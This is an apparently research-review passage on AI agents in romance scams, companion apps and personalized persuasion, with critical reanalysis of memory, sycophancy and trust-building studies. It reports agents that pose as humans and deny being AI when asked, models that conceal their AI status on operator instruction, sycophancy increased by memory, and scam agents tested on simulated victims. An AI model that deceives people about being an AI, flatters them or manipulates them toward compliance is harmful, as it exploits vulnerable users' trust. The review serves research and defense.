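Those who think serious harm is rare can also point to how little research there is on the worst cases. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) reports that long use of chatbots has been linked to delusions, hospital stays and several deaths, but that systematic studies remain sparse. For AI companions, the review of humanlike AI warns that observational studies can't establish harm, because isolated people may be more likely to seek out intensive use.

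The same gaps make it hard to show that harm is rare. Nobody can estimate from news reports and lawsuits how often severe cases occur, and observational evidence of relief has similar problems to observational evidence of harm. Even if only a small group is at risk, that may not be much comfort, because the average across all users could look excellent while a model harmed a vulnerable few, as one learned to do in the simulation by Williams and colleagues.

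### Which views fit together

*Agentic Relationship Harm* (2026) separates two questions that people often treat as one: whether an AI encourages its user to become attached to it, and whether it helps its user manipulate somebody else. Answering one does little to answer the other. Someone could believe that scammers will soon automate the Line and still think companion apps do most people good, or believe that AI has changed fraud very little and that companion apps are the more serious problem.

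Even within fraud, much of the disagreement is about timing. OpenAI describes what gangs have done with its models, while Gressel and colleagues mostly predict what gangs will do as prices fall. Both could be right, but they would conflict if cheap agents were already common and the number of victims still depended mainly on adverts and senior staff. Automating the weeks of conversation would then save wages without greatly increasing the number of people who lose money.

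The two views of companion apps are also compatible if most users benefit and a minority suffers serious harm. They conflict when the user's interest and the operator's diverge, for example when someone tries to cancel. A satisfied user who never tries to cancel provides no evidence about what the app would do if they did. Priorities also conflict, because regulators with limited staff can't pursue every scam and every app.

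Some operations can't be classed simply as fraud or companionship. KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* reports that Anthropic found a China-based operation that had used AI to build more than 20 dating apps and fill them with thousands of AI personas. Its operators controlled the apps, the characters and the record of every conversation, as a companion company does, but people using a dating app expect to meet other people.

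### Where they disagree

Six questions separate these views, and evidence could settle at least part of each.

- Does memory make an agent more influential? Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, point out that information about a user lets a model tailor its agreement to that person. But a remembered detail might only make a conversation more pleasant, and a good script might work nearly as well on a stranger.

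- Can an agent hold someone's trust for weeks and turn it into compliance? In a week-long experiment by Gressel and colleagues, volunteers trusted an agent more than a human partner and were more willing to install an app it recommended. Installing a harmless app is a much smaller request than handing over one's savings, though, and a romance scam usually takes longer than a week.

- What do criminals do with models now? AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* explains that this is difficult to measure because criminals conceal fraud and reports don't always identify the model. Former scam workers know what happened in their own compounds, and AI companies know what happened on their own services. Neither group can easily say how common a practice is elsewhere.

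- Does an agent cost less than a trafficked worker? The insiders said no, while Francis and colleagues calculate that it can. The answer depends on which model the gang uses and how many conversations lead nowhere, since the gang pays for the tokens in those as well.

- Whom does the memory in a companion app serve? Relief from loneliness counts in the app's favour, and tactics that make leaving harder count against it. To weigh them, researchers need to follow people over time and compare them with similar people who don't use companions, and they need to look separately at the users who are most dependent.

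- Do safeguards work? Francis and colleagues found that the most advanced models resisted running romance scams, but Wynne, in *Is This a Bot?*, found that all eight flagship models tested would hide that they were AI when the operator told them to. Both results could hold, because a request to pose as a person may look harmless when it doesn't mention fraud. AISI warns that people who don't know whether they are talking to an AI may share sensitive information more freely and become easier to manipulate. Requiring agents to identify themselves could therefore protect scam victims, but it would do much less for users of companion apps, who generally know that they are talking to software.

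## Whether remembering a person makes an agent more persuasive

Memory could make an agent more persuasive in at least three ways. Suppose the bereaved woman's subscription is about to run out. An agent that remembers her could choose a better argument, such as pointing out that she uses the app most on Sunday evenings. It could make her feel known, so that she gives its suggestions more weight. Or it could agree with her more, because it knows what she thinks. If she is already inclined to keep paying, agreeing with her may be enough to get her to renew.

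If remembering a person helps an agent argue better, that person's opinions and decisions should change. If it makes the person feel known, they should report feeling closer to the agent. The agent's replies show whether it agrees with the person more often. A gain on one of these measures doesn't guarantee a gain on another. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a paper on persuasion by language models, describes experiments in which an agent's style of talking about charity changed people's trust and empathy but didn't consistently change how much they donated.

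### What personal details add to an argument

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side for about ten minutes against either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the set-ups, the opponent received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to "astutely use this information" to persuade. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

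Participants who debated GPT-4 when it had their personal details had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent's side than participants who debated a human without those details (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). The odds were 21.9% higher for GPT-4 without the details and 15.7% lower for human opponents who had them, but either of those differences from the baseline of human opponents without details could easily be due to chance.

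The 81.2% figure therefore combines the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 and the effect of the personal details. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the details isolates their effect, a difference of 48.7%. The original article reported a p-value of 0.04 for this difference, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. In September 2026 the researchers published an *Author Correction* (2026) to fix a calculation error. The corrected p-value is 0.07, and the interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%. The researchers now write that this comparison alone can't establish that personalization helps.

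Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran much larger experiments. Across three studies, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues and rated their opinions on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers tried three ways of using personal information. The first added the person's starting opinion and their written reasons for it to the prompt. The second trained the model on conversations that came with this information and nine demographic and political details. The third used the same data to train a reward model, which then picked the most promising of several candidate replies.

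Hackenburg and colleagues report, in the version accepted by *Science*, that personal information added an average of 0.43 points across all three methods. The persuasive effect without it was 8.5 points. No method added more than one point in any study, while other changes added much more.

| Change | Extra persuasion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information | 0.43 |
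| Using ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Picking replies with a reward model trained on persuasion (open models) | 2.32 |
| Replacing the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with the March 2025 version | 3.50 |

Most of the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them state more factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation and estimated that this count explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between their experimental conditions. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion, so using personal information had about the same effect as adding one or two claims. An operator could therefore persuade people more by telling the model in one line to use information than by keeping a file on each person. Given that instruction, though,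 the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions.

The two sets of results are consistent with each other. After the correction, the interval in the debate experiment includes both small and large benefits, and each of the two GPT-4 conditions had only 150 debates. A researcher would need about 34,000 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of 0.43 points, assuming opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points.

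The difference in format might also matter. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it couldn't win by presenting a lot of evidence. Choosing the right points probably helps more when there is room for only a few. In the larger experiments, conversations lasted seven turns on average, and some models made more than 25 claims. If this explanation is right, personal details should matter more in a notification or an advert than in a long conversation.

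### From demographics to memories

A person's age and political party are a poor substitute for what an agent could remember after months of conversation. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) cites Teeny and Matz's argument that tailoring a message to a trait shouldn't help if the person doesn't care much about that trait. On this view, tailoring to someone's moral values or personality would be more useful than tailoring to their age.

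What people say in their own words might be even more useful. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts two experiments. In a political experiment, GPT-4 messages tailored to up to nine personal attributes did no better on average than a well-written generic message. In the other, GPT-4 responded to the conspiracy theory each participant believed, and belief fell by about 21%, an effect that lasted at least two months. But we can't tell from that drop how much a good generic rebuttal would have achieved. Hackenburg and colleagues also gave models people's own reasons for their opinions, and the gain was still under a point.

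Personalization can look much more effective than it is when a study lacks a comparison group. Yazan and colleagues describe three experiments by Lin and colleagues in which a chatbot tailored its political arguments to what each participant had said. A later analysis ranked personalization as the most effective strategy. The researchers then ran a fourth experiment that included a group given untailored answers, and found no significant difference between tailored and untailored answers.

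In their own experiment, Yazan and colleagues kept the arguments fixed and changed only how the assistant presented them. The 407 participants read an expert recommendation on a budget for flood barriers in an invented city and decided whether to approve the money. They then talked to an assistant running on GPT-5.4, which argued against the experts. The assistant explained its points through some participants' jobs, studies or hobbies, added praise and emojis for others, did both for a third group, and did neither for the rest. The plain version was the most persuasive. Either addition alone made the assistant less persuasive, but with both it was about as persuasive as the plain version.

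This counts against the idea that an agent can persuade someone just by showing that it knows them. But the tailoring was clumsy: the assistant announced that it would explain things based on the participant's background. A subtler agent might do better. Every participant also got the same arguments, so the experiment didn't test whether knowing someone helps an agent choose which arguments to use.

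Using the wrong details can be worse than using none. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of messages asking for donations. Messages tailored to the recipient raised more than generic ones in only one study, but messages tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. Agents with memory run this risk because they often fail to notice that a fact is out of date. If the woman's father has also died since the autumn, a message suggesting that she phone him could alienate her permanently.

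*Persuasion with Large Language Models* points out that personalization can only add options, since an agent that knows someone can still send the generic message. The losses in these experiments therefore come from using information badly. An agent that learned when to ignore its notes would avoid these losses, but in most of these experiments the agent was told to use whatever information it had.

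### Switching memory on and off

Studies of single conversations can't test whether a person comes to feel known by an agent. The closest test so far is *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a trial at Google DeepMind. It randomly assigned people to one of three versions of a chatbot and had them talk to it about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One version remembered nothing between sessions, another got a summary of all the earlier sessions, and the third got a description of the person based on a long questionnaire. The analysis covers the 992 people who completed all five days and passed at least one attention check.

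People rated the chatbot that remembered them through session summaries as knowing them better and tailoring its answers more, by about two thirds of a standard deviation. But they didn't feel closer to it. Average closeness was 4.18 with memory and 4.16 without. Closeness, perceived competence and perceived usefulness all rose over the five days at about the same rate with or without memory, so daily use seems to have mattered more than memory.

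Memory didn't make people say they were more likely to follow the chatbot's advice, either. After the first session, people in the memory group were less likely to say so than the control group. The chatbot had nothing to remember yet, so the difference may have come from its instructions to personalize its answers. By the end of the study, the memory group was also less likely than the control group to say that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable.

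Two results point the other way. After the last session, participants judged an AI's suggestions for unusual uses of a household object. Those who had talked to the chatbot with memory accepted, on average, about half a suggestion more than the control group when the suggestions were plausible, but no more when they were impossible. They also revealed slightly more about themselves, averaging 3.34 personal disclosures per session compared with 3.04 in the control group. Both results are exploratory, and the difference in disclosures narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons. With so many outcomes, one or two could look promising by chance. If the disclosure result holds up, though, it matters for the feedback loop, because people would tell more to an agent that remembers more.

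Kirk and colleagues varied memory over a longer period. In their four-week trial, 2,028 British adults were due to talk to a model every weekday, and a random half had a model that could see their earlier chats. Access to those chats had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model. But models that sought a relationship scored 7.4 points out of 100 higher for being engaging than models that avoided one. Akbulut and colleagues note, though, that memory in this trial did make people see the AI more as a friend than as a tool.

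Memory has clearer benefits when people want to get something done. Mehri and colleagues had 19 people solve coding, writing and maths problems over three sessions, both with an agent that remembered their preferences and with one that didn't. In the third coding session, the median conversation took 6 turns with memory and 10 without. People also reported being more satisfied with the agent that remembered. The study was small, and the participants were acting out preferences the researchers had given them.

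None of these agents was trying to sell anything or win an argument. They stored what people had said, but not which appeals had worked on them. Akbulut and colleagues also chose each day's topic, and after their chatbot heightened the emotion in conversations during a pilot, they told it not to. An agent could remember that someone is lonely on Sunday evenings and make a renewal offer then, but these trials gave the agents no chance to time their appeals that way. The week-long trust experiment by Gressel and colleagues can't isolate the effect of memory, because its agent had memory throughout. The other trials are good evidence that memory alone doesn't quickly make people feel close to a chatbot, but much weaker evidence about agents that use memory to persuade.

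### Memory and agreement

There is stronger evidence that memory can make a model agree with people. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They chose cases where the forum had decided the person was in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the person had done anything wrong.

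Each model answered with no background, with a student's full chat history, and with a short memory profile of the student. The changes in this table are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies, no background | Change with full chats | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
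| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the whole conversation history. A profile contains little except facts about the user, while most of a chat log might be about something else, such as statistics homework. But the profile also came with instructions to personalize the answer, which may account for some of the increase.

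Some of the effect of long histories is unrelated to the user. When Jain and colleagues replaced the students' chats with unrelated conversations of the same length, sycophancy still rose by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All five models are now old, and the newest, GPT-5.1, didn't become significantly more sycophantic with either kind of history. Memory therefore doesn't inevitably make a model sycophantic, and developers may be able to train sycophancy away.

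The same researchers tested whether models slant political explanations towards the user's views. Two models explained policies on subjects such as immigration and taxes, and students rated how closely each explanation matched their own politics. The match improved by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale, but only when the model could infer the student's views correctly from the chats. A model with a longer record would presumably infer those views correctly more often.

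Kelley and Riedl later tried to find out what causes the agreement. They compared personal information with neutral text and with bare demographics, to check that extra text alone wasn't responsible. They found that personalization made models more emotionally aligned with users, but its effect on whether the models kept an independent view depended on their role. This might help explain why a model can be more comforting when it has personal information about a user and still tell them they are wrong.

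How software inserts memories may also matter. *PersistBench* (2026), a set of tests for harmful effects of memory, notes that many deployed systems insert every stored memory before every question. The woman's views on her brother would then be in the context window both when she asks who was at fault in an argument with him and when she asks about her tax return. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) describes a newer set of tests, MemSyco-Bench, which checks whether a stored preference changes a model's answer to a factual question and whether the model relies on something the user once said over the evidence it is given.

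Agreement can get in the way of persuasion. An agent that always agrees with a customer who wants to cancel will lose the customer. But agreement can still change what people do. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic advice made people less willing to act considerately in a conflict with someone else. A little encouragement may be enough to sway someone who is wavering, such as a scam victim who half believes in an investment or a subscriber who feels guilty about leaving.

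### Learning to sell from ten years of conversations

The memories in these trials held facts about people. MERIT, the car insurance agent built by Kirti and colleagues, also records how people respond to persuasion. Its memory holds the strategy weights, the estimates of trust and price sensitivity, the log of haggling, and a summary of each year's conversation that includes the customer's income bracket, their personality type, and whether they renewed.

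The estimates of trust and price sensitivity change gradually. After each turn, the software calculates

xₜ = γxₜ₋₁ + (1 − γ)sₜ

where xₜ is the new estimate, xₜ₋₁ is the old one, sₜ is what the latest turn suggests, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the past counts. If γ is 0.9 and estimated trust is 0.6, one suspicious reply that suggests trust of only 0.1 lowers the estimate to 0.55. One bad-tempered message therefore doesn't wipe out years of goodwill.

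The strategy weights depend on the customer's average readiness to decide over the last few turns, so they can easily reward the wrong strategy. If a logical argument convinces a customer and the agent then makes an emotional appeal, the emotional appeal gets credit too.

MERIT collects good replies from the earliest 80% of each customer's conversations and stores them with GPT-5's explanations of why they suit that customer. During a new conversation, the software looks up the customer's overall record, the most relevant past sessions and the eight explanations that best fit the moment. The model never changes, so an operator could do this with a model it only rents.

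Kirti and colleagues compared MERIT with 11 other set-ups, including a model with no memory, several general-purpose memory systems, and two methods that draw lessons from past successes and failures. An AI judge scored the replies. Human raters also compared MERIT with an agent that kept summaries, using 75 pairs of dialogues written with the smaller of the two models tested. They thought MERIT did more to move the customer towards buying in 51 pairs and less in 15.

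These scores measure how persuasive a reply looks, and nobody measured whether MERIT sold more insurance than the other agents. The customers were also unusually easy to know, because researchers gave each one a fixed personality and income bracket, and the agent's memory contained both. A real insurer would have to guess a customer's personality. Life events changed the customers according to simple rules. For example, losing a job always made someone more sensitive to price, and an agent can learn such rules without learning much about people.

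The experiment also used one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in too many roles. It wrote the simulated customers' replies, rated the exchanges that shaped which strategies appeared in the data, and scored the finished agents. If Gemini overestimates how well people respond to a mention of last year's accident, that error could affect the whole experiment without anyone noticing. A real customer might find the remark creepy, or get a quote from another insurer and never explain why.

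In the simulation, conversations contained slightly more emotional appeals and slightly fewer logical arguments in years when a customer had an accident or another major event. This could be ordinary tact, but an agent that had learned that people are easier to persuade when they are upset would behave the same way, so the pattern is worth checking in real sales.

### Renewals, cancellations and adverts

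A company could test the effect of memory directly on its customers. For example, an insurer could hide past conversations from its agent for a random half of its customers, then compare renewals. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 80% of customers normally renew and that memory raises this by 0.43 percentage points, the same amount that personal information added to political persuasion. The insurer would gain 4,300 renewals per million customers, but would need about 135,000 people in each half of the test to detect the change reliably. A large firm could do that in one renewal season. Customers, and any regulator relying on their complaints, would have almost no chance of noticing the effect.

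Memory can also make money for a company without making its agent more persuasive. MERIT's haggling record shows which concessions were enough in the past. If a customer threatened to cancel last year and stayed for a 5% discount, the agent has no reason to open with 15% this year. This is hard bargaining of the kind salespeople have always done.

It is harder to say whether an agent that remembers real customers sells more. The system that raised orders on Taobao doesn't hold conversations, so evidence from written messages is more relevant. Akbulut and colleagues describe work by Matz and colleagues in which ChatGPT wrote messages to match people's psychological profiles. These messages had more influence than generic ones on how much people were willing to pay or donate.

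An advert inside a chatbot could draw on much more information about a person than a personality test provides. For example, it could use a conversation about back pain in March to recommend a mattress in June. Companies can also combine chats with other records. Jain and colleagues note that Google's Gemini can use a person's web search history, and that Meta's AI app tailors its answers with data from Facebook and Instagram. Choosing the right point may help most in adverts because they are short.

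Where the advert appears probably matters even more. People can recognise a labelled advert beside an answer and discount it. A paid recommendation inside the answer benefits from whatever trust they place in the chatbot as an adviser, and that trust doesn't depend on memory. In the flood barrier experiment, most people who had first accepted the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the assistant. This happened with every version of the assistant, including the one that had no information about them.

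## Whether an agent can build trust over days and turn it into compliance

People in the memory trials knew they were talking to a chatbot, and nobody had told the chatbot to get anything from them. In a romance-baiting scam, the victim thinks the partner is human and the partner is working towards a request. Gressel and colleagues tested that combination on volunteers. They ran a platonic version of the Line, the trust-building stage, for seven days, and replaced the Sinker with a request to install a harmless app.

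### A week of texting two strangers

The researchers recruited 36 volunteers through the first author's university and its networks. Four took part in a pilot. Of the 32 who started the main study, 10 dropped out, which left 14 women and 8 men from 12 countries. Each of them texted two partners on WhatsApp, one human and one an agent, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The participants believed that both partners were human and that the study was about how people form relationships online.

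Both partners followed a seven-day plan that the researchers had drawn from scam playbooks and victims' chats. The agent spent the first days on small talk, food, hobbies and childhood memories. On day 4 it claimed to be ill, to win sympathy, and on day 5 it mentioned helping a friend improve a productivity app. On day 7 it brought up the end of the study and asked the participant to download and review that app, a real product from the official app stores. The human partner also recommended an app on day 7, but it was a puzzle game.

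Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the agent's messages, and GPT-4o wrote its summaries. The agent's prompt contained the daily summaries, the most recent messages, an invented life story and the plan for the day. Other components made the agent's typing and timing look human, and restarted the conversation after a long silence if the participant seemed open to it. The software summarised each day only once, so no details were lost through repeated summarising. But a week is too short to show much about what happens when the record gets long.

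Even within a week, the agent sometimes forgot things, including a participant's name and that it had already introduced itself to someone. It blamed its own forgetfulness, and participants readily accepted the excuse. People forget names too, so such a lapse doesn't reveal that an agent is an AI to someone who already believes it is human. Tests that count how many facts a system recalls may therefore overstate how much an agent must remember to scam someone.

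### How much people trusted the agent

At the end of the week, participants rated both partners from 1 to 5 on 13 statements from established scales. The researchers compared each person's two ratings with paired t-tests.

| Scale | What the statements are about | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | Being able to talk freely to the partner and confide in them | 0.004 |
| Connection | Feeling more positive, connected or less lonely after talking | 0.020 |
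| Reliableness | Expecting the partner to keep promises and turn up | 0.076 |
| Virtual trust | Trusting the partner online and sharing personal details | 0.085 |
| Overall | Average of the scales | 0.007 |

The agent scored higher than the human on every scale, but the differences in reliableness and virtual trust could be due to chance. *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*, a WIRED article (Greenberg, 2026), gives average trust scores of 3.78 for the agent and 3.31 for the human. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from those averages and the p-value of 0.007, is about 0.14 to 0.80 points. The agent's lead is probably real for people like the participants, but it could be small.

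The lead is also clearest on questions about confiding in the partner, which matter least to a thief, and weaker on expecting the partner to keep a promise. The overall score includes the connection scale, which asks whether talking to the partner helped with loneliness. Someone could agree with that and still refuse to lend the partner money. If we correct for testing four scales, the usual significance threshold of 0.05 drops to 0.0125, and only emotional trust passes it.

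Participants called the agent a good listener, and one described its company as "almost addictive". They sent 70% to 80% of all their messages to the agent and the rest to the human. They may have written to it more because they liked it, but they may also have come to like it because it was available. The human partners texted as part of their regular work, while the agent could answer within minutes for most of the day. That availability would be an advantage in a scam, since a worker in a compound may be handling dozens of victims at once, but it is a different advantage from being better at choosing what to say.

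### Whether the trust led to compliance

The agent got 46% of participants to install its app, compared with 18% for the human partner. Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant in the final version of their paper, which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, but they report neither the counts nor a test. With 22 participants, 18% must be four people, and 46% is probably ten people (45.5%, rounded up).

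Each participant received both requests, so the right test compares each person's two responses. The exact version of McNemar's test does this using only participants who installed one app but not the other, because the rest don't show which partner was more persuasive. It gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if both partners were equally persuasive. The result depends on how many participants installed both apps, which the paper doesn't report.

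| Installed both apps | Only the agent's | Only the human's | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |

The difference is statistically significant at the usual threshold only if everyone who complied with the human also complied with the agent. That is possible, because people who do one favour often do another. But if the two decisions were unrelated, we would expect about two people to have installed both, and the p-value would be 0.11. A study that gave each person one partner would need about 42 people with each kind of partner to detect a gap this large reliably, according to the formula used earlier for comparing two opening messages.

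The agent and the human partner made different requests, and a larger sample wouldn't fix that. The agent always asked for help with something it claimed to have worked on and had first mentioned two days earlier. The human always suggested a game, and the paper describes no similar build-up to it. Plenty of people would review a friend's project out of kindness but ignore the same friend's recommendation for a puzzle game. According to Greenberg, the researchers used different apps because the same request from both partners might have made participants suspicious, but they could have kept the two apps and swapped them for half of the participants.

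The paper also doesn't report whether the people who trusted the agent most were the ones who installed its app. Its argument is that the agent wins more trust and that this extra trust makes people comply. The trust scales support the first claim, but without a link between trust and installation, the higher compliance might have come from a better request.

The request was also easy to grant. The app was free and came from an official store, and participants knew a university was running the study. When the agent mentioned that the study was ending, some of them may have thought the request was part of the study. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that their figure doesn't predict how many people would lose money.

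### Amateurs and professionals

The human partners were people from the first author's university, not scammers, and had six hours of training over two days, with some feedback after the pilot. Greenberg writes that the researchers describe the human texter as an expert in romance scams, which is hard to reconcile with the paper. Gressel and colleagues note that their partners lacked the months of practice and the desperation of people forced to run scams, and they expect a real gang to do better.

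That caveat tends to be left out when others cite the result. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted fraud, calls the 46% and 18% "direct empirical evidence that generative AI already outperforms human operators". The experiment didn't include any operators, so it can't provide that evidence. A trafficked worker has more practice than a university employee, but may also be exhausted, frightened and writing through a translation tool, so we don't know which of them would do better. Gressel and colleagues also don't say how many human partners they used. If there were only a few, one unengaging partner could account for much of the gap.

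The daily contact rule also made the agent's task easier. In a real scam, most people never answer the first message, and many who do soon lose interest. Participants in the study had agreed to talk for at least 15 minutes a day, so the agent never had to win a reply from someone who was free to ignore it. The dropouts may also have affected the results. One passage of the paper says the 10 people who dropped out left for reasons unrelated to the study, but another mentions time and interest. If some of them were bored by their partners, the results leave out people on whom the approach had failed. That would inflate the results for both partners, so it would cast more doubt on the 46% than on the comparison between them.

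The evidence that the agent could pass as human is stronger. Greenberg reports that only one participant worked out without help that a partner was an AI. Some others had doubts, often because the agent seemed to know so much, and a few asked if it was an AI. It said no, as its instructions required, and nearly all of them believed it.

After the week ended, the researchers told the 22 participants that one of their partners had been an AI and asked which one. Twenty chose correctly. Guessing would produce at least 20 correct answers only about once in 16,500 tries. Gressel and colleagues attribute the result to hindsight bias, the tendency to find something obvious once we know it. That might explain why participants felt they should have noticed, but not how they picked the right partner before anyone told them which one was the AI. They must have picked up on real differences during the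 week and either explained them away or never thought to ask what they meant.

This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that people can often spot an agent once they seriously consider the possibility. But the participants could also compare the agent with a human partner, which someone like the bereaved woman, texting a single attentive stranger, could not do.

### Weeks of conversation with real scammers

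The researchers stopped after a week because they didn't want participants to become too attached. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence about longer conversations, but with the roles reversed. It describes CHATTERBOX, a system from the University of California San Diego in which a language model plays the victim and talks to real scammers. The system is meant to collect complete records of scams, which researchers rarely get to see.

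The team created 37 fictional people, each with a job, a family, hobbies and computer-generated selfies, and gave them accounts on the social networks Truth Social and Bluesky. The accounts never approached anyone directly. When a scammer wrote to one, the model answered in character, using a fixed description of the person and a time-stamped record of the messages. If the scammer wanted to move to a private messaging app, as most did, the model steered the conversation to WhatsApp and continued it there.

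CHATTERBOX had much more human help than the agent in the trust experiment. Staff decided whether to answer each new contact and picked the opening reply from a short list. They approved the first ten exchanges with each scammer, checked the conversation again after every ten more messages from the scammer, and confirmed every selfie and every move to WhatsApp. They could also rewrite a reply at any time. The average conversation had only 44 messages, so staff supervised a good part of it.

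The system ran for seven weeks in the summer of 2025. It received messages from 4,725 scammer accounts and exchanged messages with 568 of them. Conversations of at least ten turns lasted 7.8 days on average, and the longest reached 487 messages over 46 days. The paper reports in one place that more than half lasted over 3.5 days and in another that more than half lasted over 5. Conversations that moved to WhatsApp were about three times as long, with a median of 55 or 73 messages depending on where they began.

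In one conversation from an earlier pilot, a scammer who claimed to be a Ukrainian beautician asked to switch to WhatsApp after five days, then sent daily greetings, photographs and questions about meals. When the model wrote that it tried to be in bed by 23:00, the scammer replied that their own bedtime was 23:30. The scammer brought up Bitcoin within the first ten days, and on day 12 pressed the supposed victim to install a trading app from outside the official store. The researchers let the exchange run to 28 days without installing anything, and the scammer wrote, "I'm very worried about you". A request to install an app on day 7 is therefore somewhat early.

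In early trials, OpenAI's models and Llama 3 70B often refused to share personal details or follow a scammer's requests, and wrote long, stilted messages. Some scammers asked if they were talking to an AI. Llama 3 models sometimes ended up writing streams of emoticons. Without a clock in the prompt, the model wished people good morning in the evening and didn't apologise after days of silence. Models also wrote both sides of the conversation, or added a comment on whether their own message was appropriate. For a while, staff had to choose the best of several drafts. The team eventually used DeepSeek-V3 and then Kimi K2, two open models that followed the instructions better. Both are now well behind the best models.

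Spokoyny and colleagues report that in most conversations, scammers also asked a question to check whether the system was a genuine victim. They asked for a selfie in about a fifth of conversations, and the system sent one in about half of those cases. It couldn't make voice or video calls. Some Nigerian scammers used the code word "alaye" to check whether they were talking to another scammer, and the system asked what it meant.

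CHATTERBOX therefore answers one doubt about the week-long experiment by showing that a supervised model can stay in character for weeks with strangers who have a financial reason to be suspicious. It is weaker evidence about trust, because a scammer will keep writing to an odd or forgetful victim if there may be money at the end. *Send to which account?* (2025), which describes a similar system that answers scammers by email, mentions an older phone bot called Lenny. Lenny stalled callers with only repetitive recorded clips, so a long conversation isn't proof that the model was convincing.

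Playing the victim is also the easier role. A victim can be vague, slow and bad with technology, and CHATTERBOX never had to revive a conversation that the scammer had dropped. An agent running the scam would have to keep a reluctant person interested. Even so, many of the conversations ended before the scam had got very far. Only 17% contained any of the links, email addresses, payment accounts or similar details that the researchers hoped to collect, although 37% of those that moved to WhatsApp did. Cryptocurrency details typically appeared only after more than 70 messages.

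Scambaiting conversations may become harder to sustain. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) models an arms race in which scammers use agents to tell real victims from decoys, while defenders' agents try to keep scammers talking until they reveal payment details. Both sides of a conversation could then be software, and its length would not be evidence of how people respond.

### Agents tested on simulated victims

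Most other work on autonomous scam agents uses simulated victims, and nearly all of it concerns a single conversation. *ScamAgents* (Badhe, 2025) describes an agent built for phone scams, such as fake prizes and calls impersonating health insurers. The agent divides its goal into smaller steps, remembers what the other person has said and changes its approach when they express doubt. It remembers only within one session, so it never has to resume a relationship the next day.

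The victims were simple programs with fixed responses, one compliant, one sceptical and one cautious. A run counted as a full success if the agent completed four steps, including gaining trust and getting sensitive information, without the underlying model refusing or losing track of the conversation. Averaged over five kinds of scam, the agent fully succeeded in 69% of runs with Llama 3 70B, 60% with GPT-4 and 49% with Claude 3.7. But the results don't fit the experiment as described. Badhe reports 20 runs for each combination of model and scam, so the success rate for each combination should be a multiple of 5%, yet the reported rates include 43%, 59% and 71%.

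People did take part in another test, but only as readers. Five raters compared 50 of the agent's transcripts with 50 from real scam calls. They scored the agent at 3.6 out of 5 for persuasiveness and the real scammers at 3.9. The agent's calls therefore looked nearly as persuasive as real ones, at least to people who had nothing at stake. The agent may also lose track of details. In the paper's sample conversation, a user gives his name as John Doe and the agent thanks Ms. Robinson, though somebody may have changed the name for publication. The system can turn its text into speech, but the evaluation used only transcripts.

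Some evidence comes from real phone conversations. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of synthetic voices, describes ViKing, a system that combines a language model with speech software and a phone line. In controlled experiments, ViKing got people to reveal sensitive information at substantial rates. These calls are closer to real fraud than tests with a scripted victim, but a caller who poses as an official relies on authority and urgency and doesn't need to build trust over days.

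Newer studies use better models as scammers but still don't test them on human targets. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) analyses dialogues that models wrote with each other, and the only humans involved were annotators who knew the material was fictional. OpenAI's MakeMePay test, which the company has reported in documents accompanying its models, also uses two models, one playing a con artist and the other playing someone who has just received $100.

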